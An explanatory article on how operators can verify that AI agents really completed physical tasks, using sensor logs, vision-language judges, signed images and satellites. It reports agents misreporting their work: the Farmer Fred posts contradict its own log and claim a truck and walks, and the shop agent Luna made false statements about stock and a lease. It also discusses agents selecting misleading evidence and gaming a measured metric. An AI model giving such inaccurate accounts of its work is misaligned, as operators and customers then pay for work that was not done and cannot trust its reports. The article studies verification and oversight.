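# Human witnesses or automated sensors: how to verify what AI agents did in the physical world

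## What has to be verified when an AI agent reports a physical task done

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Many agents act only on other software, but some also act on the physical world through machines they control or people they instruct. By 2026, agents had ordered stock for a shop, arranged the planting of a field and run laboratory instruments. An agent's operator is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for it. When an agent reports that a physical task is done, the operator, or a customer about to pay, needs a way to check that it was.

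Sensors and satellites can record the work, or people can inspect it and sign a report of what they saw. Other systems combine the two or bring in a third party when someone objects. Researchers have measured these methods mostly on human firms, in supply chains and environmental monitoring, and very little on AI agents. But agents already produce reports that need checking. One unusually well documented case concerns a plot of sweet corn in Iowa.

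### Farmer Fred and the Iowa corn

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set up an agent called "Farmer Fred" with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its Claude models as agents. Vicki Xu's *Can AI Grow Corn?* (2026) traces the project to a discussion with the investor Fred Wilson, who argued that AI can write code but cannot affect the physical world. The agent's goal was to get 80-day sweet corn onto a stall at the Union Square Greenmarket in New York by 2 August. The agent has no machinery. It sends emails, checks its inbox and the weather every six hours, keeps a public log and posts on X. Dan Nelson, who works a family farm in Iowa, was responsible for the farming.

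The log for June 2026 repeatedly records the planting as complete on 22 May, based on an email under Nelson's name with the subject "Planting of ordered seeds now complete". In public posts from the same fortnight, the agent wrote that nothing had been planted yet. On 4 June it wrote that the corn would go in "this week", and on 8 June that the soil had reached 65°F and it was time to plant. On 12 June it wrote that the soil was at 55°F, a little short of the 60°F that corn needs, that the seeds were "sitting in my truck, waiting", and that Fred had been "walking the plot every morning". About eleven seconds before that post went out, the agent had logged the corn as three weeks past planting.

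Claims in the posts about having a truck or taking walks can be rejected without investigation, because software can do neither. The posts also contradict each other. The soil is warm enough in the 8 June post but still warming toward the minimum in the 11 June post. The sides of the original argument change too, with Goldstein as the doubter on 4 June and Wilson as the doubter by 10 June. Nelson was the only party to the dispute over the planting who could stand in the field. Xu also lists seeds in the ground among Fred's achievements as of spring 2026, though that list may rest on the agent's own website. Nelson was therefore almost certainly right, and the agent's public self-report (its own statement about whether a task is done) was wrong. Some doubt remains because the June entries cite no photograph, no sensor reading and no check on who had sent the email.

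The explanation is probably mundane. The posts were scheduled for every second day, and they read as if the routine that wrote them had been given a folksy persona and some temperatures, but not the log. Anyone who followed the project only on X would have had no hint of this.

The log was not a good record of the agent's own work either. Nelson's email had also asked about monitoring equipment, and for almost two weeks the agent listed answering it as the top priority in nearly every check. On 13 June it logged that it had been "consistently addressing this for over a week", but the field for executed actions in that entry reads "none", as it does in the others. On 7 June the agent recorded that Nelson had been asking for five days, and on 8 June for three, which suggests that it kept rereading one message. Xu had a similar problem. Fred's website had published Xu's email address, and the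 agent promised three times to remove it, but traces of the contact details stayed up. Xu could at least check that promise by loading the page.

In a second case, the start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary, according to NBC News reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), reports that Luna also made false statements about ordering products.

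Tea came up again a few weeks after the April opening, in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, where Luna listed it as stock and said its margin was often 30% to 40%. The shop may have had some by then. The interviewer did catch one false statement because it concerned the interviewer directly. Luna had ended an earlier call by promising to call back, but it cannot make outbound calls.

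### Why software cannot look for itself

A program works on the data it receives. Fred's information about the field came from a weather feed and an inbox, and if an email had been false, the log would have looked the same. A camera would help, but the agent would then depend on the camera pointing at the right field on the right day, and on nobody having swapped the file. Instruments can also give wrong readings without any tampering. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, describes a laboratory sensor that reports a plausible number after a calibration fault.

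Blockchain developers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and update by shared rules. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. The contract can verify a digital signature or a sum from the data it has, but it cannot check whether a parcel is on a doorstep. Somebody or something outside the ledger, called an "oracle", has to supply that fact. If the oracle reports a delivery that never happened, the contract will still release the money.

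In *The Agent Economy*, Minghui Xu (2026) takes the classic question of how to bring real-world data reliably onto a blockchain and restates it for agents, asking how an agent can prove its actions in the real world "without human intervention". In Xu's examples, an agent hired to run a computation can submit a cryptographic proof of the result, which the contract checks before paying. An agent hired to maintain infrastructure or deliver goods has no equivalent proof to submit. Existing oracle services such as Chainlink rely on data feeds that people operate, or on trusted third parties. Xu argues that these fail between agents, where the verifier may itself be an automated system without legal recourse. The paper calls for new kinds of oracle but does not describe one.

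Part of the difficulty comes from Xu's goal of making agents economically independent of people, which rules out the obvious remedy of asking a person to check. An operator who is willing to phone a neighbour of the farm, or to hire a witness to go and look, has an easier problem, though not a trivial one.

An oracle problem can arise without a blockchain, as it did with Fred's log, where the oracle was an email. The standards that now connect agents to tools and to one another leave the same problem unsolved. Zhu and Cai discuss the two main ones, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and point out that neither establishes that a "completed" status matches the state of the world that the person delegating the task wanted. They use "verifiable" only for cases where evidence from outside the model's own narrative can confirm that the task succeeded, that the agent kept to the rules,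 and what the important side effects were. By that standard, they conclude from literature up to August 2026 that agents have gained ways of acting faster than anyone has gained evidence that the results can be verified.

### Five claims inside the word "done"

A verifier also needs to know what to check, because "done" is a vague report. It can contain at least five claims, any of which may be false while the others are true.

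| Claim | In the corn case | What an instrument can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act took place | Seeds went into the soil | Seed flow, movement of the planter | Very little, if the act leaves a trace |
| At this place and time | The chosen plot, 22 May | Position, clock time | Which plot a loose instruction meant |
| In this quantity | 10,000 square feet | Area, count, weight | What counts as a unit |
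| To this quality | Right variety, even spacing, proper depth | Spacing, depth | Whether the work is good enough for its purpose |
| With this effect and no unreported damage | Corn comes up and ripens; fences and drains are intact | Plants per row some weeks later | What caused the result, and what harm to look for |

The email's subject line covers the first claim, and the word "ordered" may also cover the quantity. It doesn't cover how deep the seeds were planted, and it was written too early to cover whether they would grow.

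Instruments can do most of the checking of act, place, time and quantity, using tools such as a counter on the planter or a model that judges from camera images whether a machine has succeeded. Zhu and Cai write that fixed-rule checks are strongest where the facts are already structured, as in a database field, a transaction receipt or a safety interlock on a device. No single test can verify a goal such as treating a person fairly, so for such goals they recommend layering machine checks for whatever a machine can check, tests specific to the trade, and an accountable person for what remains.

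Some aspects of quality, such as planting depth, can be measured, while others, such as the neatness of a paint job, are matters of opinion. An operator can make some of them measurable by writing more specific instructions. For example, "plant at two inches" gives a probe something to measure, while "plant properly" does not. The operator has to do this before the work starts, because a standard that someone chooses afterwards can be chosen to fit the result. Zhu and Cai likewise want the objective, the place of work and the origin of the measurements fixed before execution wherever possible.

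The effect of a task is harder to verify, partly because it arrives late. For days, Fred logged that the corn "should be emerging", an inference from the calendar, and on 12 June admitted that the project was "flying blind on field conditions". A task can also succeed on every other count and still miss its purpose. Sweet corn planted on 22 May that takes 80 days to mature is ready on about 10 August, eight days after the date set for the market. If the crop had failed, counting dead plants would not have shown whether the planting or the weather was to blame.

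Unreported damage may be the hardest thing to rule out, because the claim is that something did not happen. An instrument covers only what someone thought to measure, so a soil probe won't detect a broken fence. A person who walks the field might notice the fence without being told to look for it. This is probably the best argument for sending people, even where sensors are cheaper and more exact for everything else.

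The distinction also matters outside farming, in robotic laboratories. A-Lab is an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. Zhu and Cai note that the A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026 revising its claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. The correction concerned what the robots had made, rather than whether they had run.

Small shortfalls in each claim also add up. If each of the five claims holds for 98% of an agent's tasks, and the failures are independent, all five hold for only about 90% of tasks ($0.98^5 \approx 0.904$). A completion rate means little unless readers know which claims it covers. Zhu and Cai ask researchers to report separately which tasks were attempted, technically completed, compliant with policy and externally verified.

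### Ground truth, false passes and false fails

A check is judged by comparing it with what is usually called ground truth, the record that the parties agree to treat as what happened. That record can be wrong. In Fred's log, 22 May became ground truth on the basis of one email, and the agent used that date to work out the crop's age and expected date of emergence. Errors in the record also distort the measured accuracy of other checks. If the record is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect check will appear to be wrong in 2% of cases.

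A check can produce a false pass, which accepts a task that was not done, or a false fail, which rejects a task that was done. In the Farmer Fred case, accepting the agent's promise to remove Xu's details would have produced a false pass, because the agent had not removed them. Using its posts to check on the planting would have produced a false fail, because Nelson had finished the work.

After a false pass, someone pays for work that wasn't done, and the next job may start on top of work that does not exist. After a false fail, someone goes unpaid for work they did, or the operator orders the job again. Repeating a step in software is often harmless or easy to undo, but a second planting on top of the first is neither. Zhu and Cai observe that the physical world has no general equivalent of restoring a saved copy.

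How often each error turns up depends on the agents as much as on the check, and the result can be surprising. Suppose that agents finish 95% of their tasks, and that a check passes 98% of the finished tasks and 10% of the unfinished ones. These figures are invented for the arithmetic. Over 10,000 tasks they give:

| | Check passes | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
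| Task not finished | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,360 tasks that pass the check, 50 (about 0.5%) are undone, compared with 5% without any check, so the check is worth having. But of the 640 tasks it rejects, 190 (about 30%) were done. Although the check wrongly rejects only 2% of finished tasks, finished tasks outnumber unfinished ones nineteen to one, so these errors make up a large share of all rejections.

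In general, let $p$ be the share of tasks that agents finish, $s$ the share of finished tasks that the check passes, and $f$ the share of unfinished tasks that it passes. Then

$$\text{undone among passes} = \frac{(1-p)f}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

$$\text{done among rejections} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Even with the same check, the share of passes and rejections that are wrong depends on how often the agents finish their tasks. If they finish only 70%, about 4% of the tasks that pass were not done, and about 5% of rejections are mistaken. If they finish 99%, only about 0.1% of the tasks that pass were not done, but 69% of rejections fall on completed work. A rejection by itself is therefore weaker evidence of undone work when the agents are more reliable. At 99%, an operator who automatically withholds payment on every rejection will mostly withhold it from people and machines that did the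 job.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The check in the table gives the right answer for 97.6% of tasks, but passing every task without looking would be right for 95%. Anyone selling a check should have to state both error rates and how many of the tasks in the trial had actually been finished.

The example also assumes that the check always passes 10% of unfinished tasks. That share may change once the agent or the worker can influence what evidence the check receives. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent can select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful, and that using the acting model as the only judge adds correlated errors. If the check passed half of the unfinished tasks instead of a tenth, 2.6% of the passed tasks would be unfinished, about five times the previous share. The operator would see only that slightly more tasks were passing, and might well conclude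 that the agents had improved.

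## Records made by the machine that did the work

Most machines an agent could direct keep some record of their work, and an operator looking for evidence will usually start there. Nelson's email about the Iowa corn gave the agent a date and little else. A planter with an onboard computer could have recorded a position, a time and a seed count for every few feet of row. That record would be better evidence, but it can still mislead, and whoever holds it may not share it.

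### A driverless planter and its map

In the spring of 2026, Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer, became the first in the United States to plant an entire crop autonomously. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes his routine. A text message woke the tractor's computer at about 5:30 a.m. By six, Pottinger had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which pulled an eight-row planter until around midnight. If the rows are 30 inches apart, as is common for corn, each pass covers 20 feet, and Pottinger's 2,000 acres come to about 825 miles of passes with nobody in the cab. An AI agent could send the same text message, and the evidence of what the tractor did next would be the same.

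Many modern planters save an as-applied map, a plan of the field coloured by how much seed went where. Sprayers make similar maps for chemicals. Software assembles these pictures of the work from several measurements, each of which can be wrong in different ways.

The position comes from a satellite-navigation receiver, which calculates where its antenna is. The antenna usually sits on the tractor, and the seed drops some yards behind it, so the software shifts every point back by a distance that someone entered when hitching up the planter. If that distance is wrong, the whole map shifts but still looks normal. Mismatched clocks cause a similar error. If the seed counter's clock runs two seconds behind the receiver's and the tractor is moving at five miles an hour, each count appears on the map about 15 feet from where the seed fell. Cameras also record the ground, but only from one angle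 and only when there is enough light and not too much dust.

The log of the actuators (the parts that move things, such as the motor that turns the seed meter) needs the closest reading, because it may record either the computer's commands to the motor or a sensor's measurements. If the seed box is empty, a log of commands looks the same as it would with a full box, but a sensor that counts seeds falling through the seed tube would register none.

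Even a measured figure can fail to reveal a fault if the sensor is in the wrong place. Suppose a sprayer has 40 nozzles, a single flow meter on the main pipe, and a controller that keeps the total flow on target. If one nozzle blocks, the controller pushes about 2.6% more through each of the other 39. The map shows the correct rate across the full width, but a few weeks later weeds grow in a strip where the blocked nozzle passed.

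The machine then has to send its data. Where the mobile signal is weak, a blank stretch on the map may be unplanted ground or a file that hasn't arrived yet, and an operator who pays on the day of the work can't tell which. Finally, the operator needs a rule for deciding from the map whether the field was planted. The operator might count it as planted if 98% of its area received seed within 5% of the target rate. With the threshold at 99%, the same field could be rejected.

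If all of this works, the operator has good evidence that seed went into the ground at a certain place, time and rate. The map doesn't show what grew, though, and seeds can rot in cold soil or birds can eat them. To find out, someone has to count plants. In 30-inch rows, 17 feet 5 inches of row is a thousandth of an acre, so 24 seedlings in that length means 24,000 plants per acre. If the planter dropped 32,000 seeds per acre, a quarter of them are missing. The map can then help explain why. Gaps in the crop that line up with gaps on the map suggest a fault in the planter, while gaps where the seed count was normal suggest a problem with the soil, the weather or the seed.

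### Software that judges whether a robot succeeded

A machine can easily count seeds because they fall past a sensor one at a time. Many other tasks, such as putting an object in a box, produce no such count, and the machine's main record is video. Watching thousands of clips is tedious, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The model receives the robot's instruction and some frames from the video, then assesses whether the robot succeeded.

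*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It compared their verdicts with each source's own labels, which often came from the person running the robot. It scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A judge that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%, with results on individual sources ranging from 60% to 90%.

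Newer models do better, at least in familiar settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model to judge robot videos and tested it on 268 runs of a low-cost arm that had featured in the training data. The model scored 95.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training and saw only four frames from one camera, scored 93.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a method that judges success from a model's word probabilities, without extra training. On one collection of robot clips, if given one successful and one failed attempt, it would score the successful one higher about 96.5% of the time.

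Chen's judge did worse when the robot or the laboratory changed. On 459 attempts from settings outside its robot training, it dropped to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it started from. Its stated confidence also became less reliable. Chen had looked at the test sets while building the judge, so even these figures may overstate its performance.

The formulas for undone work among passes and finished work among rejections give a rough idea of what such scores would mean for an operator. The table assumes that agents finish 95% of their tasks and that a judge is as likely to misjudge a success as a failure.

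| Judge and test | Balanced accuracy | Undone among passes | Done among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev, familiar robot | 95.2% | 0.3% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same robot | 93.3% | 0.4% | 58% |
| RoboJev, unfamiliar settings | 78.2% | 1.4% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average over many sources | 77% | 1.5% | 85% |

So even the best of these judges, on a robot it knows, would be wrong in about half of its rejections.

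The assumption of equal errors probably makes passes look more reliable than they are. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to classify unclear cases as successes. The clearest measurement of false passes comes from 30 staged kitchen failures, of which Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 as successes in the main test and 13 in a rerun. The small sample and the gap between the two runs are reasons for caution, but individual cases point the same way. In one, a robot dropped an apple that never reached the bowl, and Google's Gemma 4 described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, a gripper appeared to hold some grapes in one camera view, but two other views showed them on the table, and Gemma classified the attempt as a success. In *RoboReward* (2026), another Google model gave five out of five for opening a drawer that had stayed shut, and two out of five for a drawer that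 the robot had opened.

The judges do well when success means that an object visibly moved, and badly when it depends on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of being seated, no model in the 14-source test got above 60%. Taking a majority vote of the three best models didn't help there. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A force sensor in the gripper might help more than a better model. Four of the 14 sources had recorded force or sound, but the judges received only pictures and the instruction, so the test didn't measure how much the extra data would help.

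Published accuracy figures for specialised judges can also be misleading. RoboFAC-7B, one of the models in the test, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set where 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labelled nearly every attempt a failure, which is enough to score about that much on such a set. RoboReward-8B came top of its developers' own ranking in January 2026, but in the 14-source test it scored 62%, against 67.5% for the general model it was trained from.

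Both tests also left out many unclear cases, which made them easier than real work. Chen collected 200 clips that robot hobbyists and laboratories had published. In 65 of them, the one person who labelled the clips could not tell from the video whether the robot had succeeded. On the other 135, Chen's judge was right 93.3% of the time. An operator can't drop unclear tasks from the accounts, so a judge for real work needs to be able to answer "cannot tell", and somebody has to deal with the tasks that get that answer. All these tests used robot arms, mostly at tabletops, so they provide little direct evidence about planters or delivery vehicles.

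### What a device signature proves

A verdict based on video also depends on having the right file. A device signature is a cryptographic mark showing which device produced a file and that nobody has changed the file since. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed fingerprint still matches the file, and a certificate from a body they trust links that key to the camera.

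The main standard for photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and several camera makers have adopted it. Nikon's manual describes a version in which the signed record can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Verifiers can use this record to rule out some simple problems, such as a picture that someone edited before it reached them or took with a different camera.

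A camera's signature on a photograph doesn't show that the scene was real or that the camera was in the right place. A camera pointed at a good print of a planted field will sign the picture just as it would sign a picture of the field. A courier who photographs a parcel on the wrong doorstep still produces a genuine, unaltered, signed photograph. The date is only as reliable as the camera's clock. Signed sensor readings have the same limits. A temperature probe lying in the sun produces an authentic reading of the temperature there, even if it was meant to measure the temperature somewhere else.

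A signature is also reliable only if the device signs only what it should. Nikon brought C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that allowed falsified images to carry valid credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, which affected genuine pictures as well as falsified ones. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the credentials on the affected pictures no longer count as proof of where they came from.

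Revoking a certificate only works if the software checking the photograph looks for the revocation. heise's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified images. An operator that pays on the basis of signed photographs therefore has to know whether its software consults an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, and what happens to payments already made if a certificate later turns out to be worthless.

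Signatures can cover the agent's software as well as its camera. Aaraj (2026), in *Technology Innovation Institute*, argues that agents' logs are often partial and hard to validate, and that firms should add hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software a computer is running. Combined with signed records, this could show that the approved version of an agent had run and kept to its permissions. Aaraj is writing about digital work such as payments. For a planter, the same technique could show that the right program had run all day, but not that any seed was planted, since the program might well have run with an empty seed box.

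### Who holds the record

Having custody of a record means holding it between the event and the check, with the ability to withhold or alter it. The company that makes or runs a machine often has custody of its data, and may also have the most to lose from it. Two crashes on American roads show how much this matters. Both involve human-run firms and their vehicles, but an agent's operator would often be in the same position.

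On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian and stopped. Its detection system did not detect the person underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the person more than 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and it later admitted to submitting a false report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

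The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the regulator in a video call but left out the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the rules required an account of what happened after the crash. The same day, Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the video in which the dragging was visible. It never corrected the written report, and another report ten days after the crash omitted the dragging again. Cruise later admitted submitting a false record, paid a $500,000 fine and accepted a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

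In this case the regulator had the evidence within a day, but the summary of it was false. Verifiers who read only the summary would have missed the error. An automatic summary might have been wrong too, because one built from the objects the car had detected would probably not have included the person under it. Asking for the raw recording is sensible, but someone then has to watch it to the end.

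In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the car's record of the crash still existed. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot driver assistance switched on went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while the driver was looking for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that within moments the car followed standard practice: it uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre and came away with files that the technician called corrupted.

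For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Working on a copy, the hacker found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said that it had held the data on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with a Tesla engineer's testimony that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

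The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million in damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge refused in February to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded a brief supporting Tesla.

The recovered snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, a distance a car covers in about 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn the driver. A sensor record could establish what the car had detected and when, but the jury still had to decide who was at fault.

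The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the parts. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not recover the data the same way from a newer Tesla, because the company has tightened access to crash data. If the manufacturer holds the only other copy, an injured person has to rely on the law to get it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people some help. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves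 otherwise.

The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it helps less when the data is gone. It also applies only to claims for injury, property damage or lost data. An operator who paid for a field that nobody planted can't use it, and would need a contract that says who keeps the planter's records, for how long, and who may see them.

### Electronic logs and the truckers

Even if the device works and the inspector can read the log, the log may change how people work. The United States in effect ran a large trial of this when it required nearly all heavy trucks to carry electronic logging devices from 18 December 2017. Truck drivers may work only limited hours, and many had recorded theirs on paper, which is easy to falsify. The electronic device records driving time automatically. In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes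 and 26 deaths a year.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined the effects of a federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks. It compared small carriers that had waited to install the devices with eight of the many large carriers that had installed them years earlier, for whom the rule changed little. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

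The likely explanation is that most of these drivers are paid by output, so when the device took away the extra hours some had been secretly working, they drove faster in the hours they had left. The device recorded hours accurately but did not limit speed. Another possible explanation is that small carriers had more freight to move in 2018. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier account of the research, Scott and colleagues say that allowing for freight volumes and the number of inspections did not change their conclusion about crashes. The comparison still rests on eight large firms, whose drivers may have differed from independent truckers in other ways.

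Nobody has run the same test on AI agents. The incentive is similar if an agent's developer trains it on one measured quantity, or its operator pays for its work by that quantity, even though the agent does not need to make up lost income. A planting agent judged on acres per day could drive too fast for even spacing, and its acreage log would still be correct. The operator could measure speed and spacing as well, but the agent could still do badly on anything the operator did not think to measure.

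The mandate did not make the devices themselves reliable either. Manufacturers certify their own models, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which keeps the official list, has since removed many that failed to meet its technical requirements. It usually gives carriers 60 days to replace a revoked device, and their drivers can go back to paper logs in the meantime.

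## Satellites and other observation from outside

A planter's map, a trucker's log and a car's crash data are all first held by someone with a stake in what they show. Remote sensing, or measurement from a distance, mainly by satellite, avoids this problem because someone other than the operator collects the data. The European Space Agency's Sentinel satellites record fields in Iowa every few days whether or not the farmers agree, and anyone can download the images.

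The argument for relying on them goes roughly like this:

1. The observer is independent of the operator, so the operator can't edit the record.
2. Coverage is complete, so no task escapes it.
3. The images go into an archive, so a verifier who becomes suspicious in August can look at May.
4. A verifier can therefore check claims about physical work cheaply, from a desk, in any number.

Satellite imagery works well for verifying some tasks, such as clearing a hundred hectares of forest, which takes weeks and leaves visible damage for years. But the argument also rests on the unstated premise that the claim is about something an image can show, and "complete" coverage has large gaps.

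None of the studies below involved AI agents. Their findings about what satellites can detect apply directly to agents' work, since a field looks the same from orbit whether a person or an AI agent had it planted. Their findings about how firms respond may not apply to AI agents.

### Pixels, passes and cloud

Sentinel-2 is a pair of satellites whose optical cameras measure reflected sunlight. In their sharpest bands, each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres on a side, and everything inside it blends into one brightness value per band. Together the satellites pass over a given place every five days, but clouds spoil many of the images.

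Sentinel-1 carries radar instead, which sends out microwave pulses and measures the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) therefore used it to find ships in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. The images are coarser, at about 20 metres' resolution, and harder to interpret. Brightness depends on shape, angle and material, so a small metal boat may show up where a wooden one of the same size doesn't. Moving objects can also appear in the wrong place. A car travelling at more than 100 km an hour on a coastal highway can show up over a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea.

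Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and a pair covers most coasts about every six days. One of the original pair stopped working in December 2021. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023), which describes a vessel-detection service for marine conservation, lists a revisit time of 14 days for the remaining satellite and a five-hour delay before its data are ready.

Between passes there is no record at all. Suppose the visible trace of an act lasts $d$ days, the satellite passes every $r$ days, and a share $q$ of passes gives a clear view. If $d$ is shorter than $r$ and the act happens at a random time, the chance of catching it is

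$$\frac{q\,d}{r}$$

Satellites cover places much more completely than they cover events. If a radar satellite passes every six days, a boat that spends 12 hours in a closed bay has about an 8% chance of being there during a pass. A van that stops for five minutes to drop off a parcel has almost no chance, and would be smaller than a pixel anyway. A ploughed field stays ploughed for weeks, so a later pass can still record it.

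The image archive has the same gaps. A verifier can re-examine an old image with better software, but has no view of the field on days when no satellite passed or clouds covered it.

### The corn plot from orbit

Farmer Fred's plot in Iowa is hard to observe by satellite, mostly because it is small. Its 10,000 square feet (about 929 square metres) equal the area of about nine Sentinel-2 pixels, but the pixel grid is fixed regardless of the plot's boundaries. A square plot of that size, about 30.5 metres on a side, would nearly always contain only four whole pixels and share another twelve with neighbouring land, even if its sides ran parallel to the grid. Quint Pottinger's 2,000 acres in Kentucky, by contrast, cover about 81,000 pixels.

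Four clean pixels might still be enough to show the plot turning green. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, while bare soil reflects both fairly evenly. Analysts often combine the two into a vegetation index:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N - R}{N + R}$$

where $N$ is the share of near-infrared light that the ground reflects and $R$ the share of red. With plausible round figures, bare soil ($N = 0.25$, $R = 0.20$) scores 0.11 and a dense crop ($N = 0.45$, $R = 0.04$) scores 0.84. Young corn that covers a tenth of the ground would raise the soil's score only to about 0.19, and a few weeds could do the same.

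When the agent posted on 12 June that the seeds were still in a truck, the corn was already three weeks old. Sentinel-2 would have passed over at least four times since the planting. If each pass had an independent, even chance of cloud, the chance that all four images were useless was only about one in sixteen. The agent could probably have got a clear image, but it would probably have shown mostly soil.

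By July, a green square would have been good evidence that something was growing. To identify maize, software compares how a pixel's reflectance changes over the season with the pattern in fields where someone has recorded the crop. It would be difficult to tell sweet corn, which is a kind of maize, from the field corn that covers much of Iowa. Pixels at the edge of the field would also cover a mixture of the crop and its surroundings. A satellite could have supported Dan Nelson's email several weeks late, on whether someone had planted a crop and roughly where. That would still have been useful, because the log had no other evidence.

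Sharper images exist. At half a metre per pixel, the plot would cover about 3,700 pixels and the rows might be visible. But no satellite photographs every field this sharply every few days, so unless someone orders an image in time, there may not be one.

Some things leave no trace that a sharper image would help with:

- which chemical a sprayer applied, although dying weeds may later show that it applied something
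- the variety of the seed and the depth of planting
- who did the work, or whether a contractor sent somebody else
- anything indoors, such as restocking the shelves of Andon Market
- whether the worker had permission to be on the land

A customer who paid for organic farming, or for a particular contractor, would learn very little from orbit.

### How a pixel becomes "forest"

Even large areas are hard to label from above. The European Union's deforestation rules, following the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, define forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees taller than five metres and a canopy over more than 10% of the ground. Young trees count if they can reach those thresholds. Land in agricultural or urban use doesn't count, however many trees stand on it. A coffee plantation under shade trees is therefore a farm, though it looks much like natural forest from above.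 Land that has been clear-cut still counts as forest if a forester is about to replant it.

In *GFC2020*, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) mapped the world's forest as it stood in 2020, at 10-metre resolution, by combining 35 existing datasets. They first merged everything that indicated trees, then removed areas where other datasets showed that the trees were too short or that the land was cropland, plantation or town. This removed 578 million hectares, or 11% of the world's tree cover.

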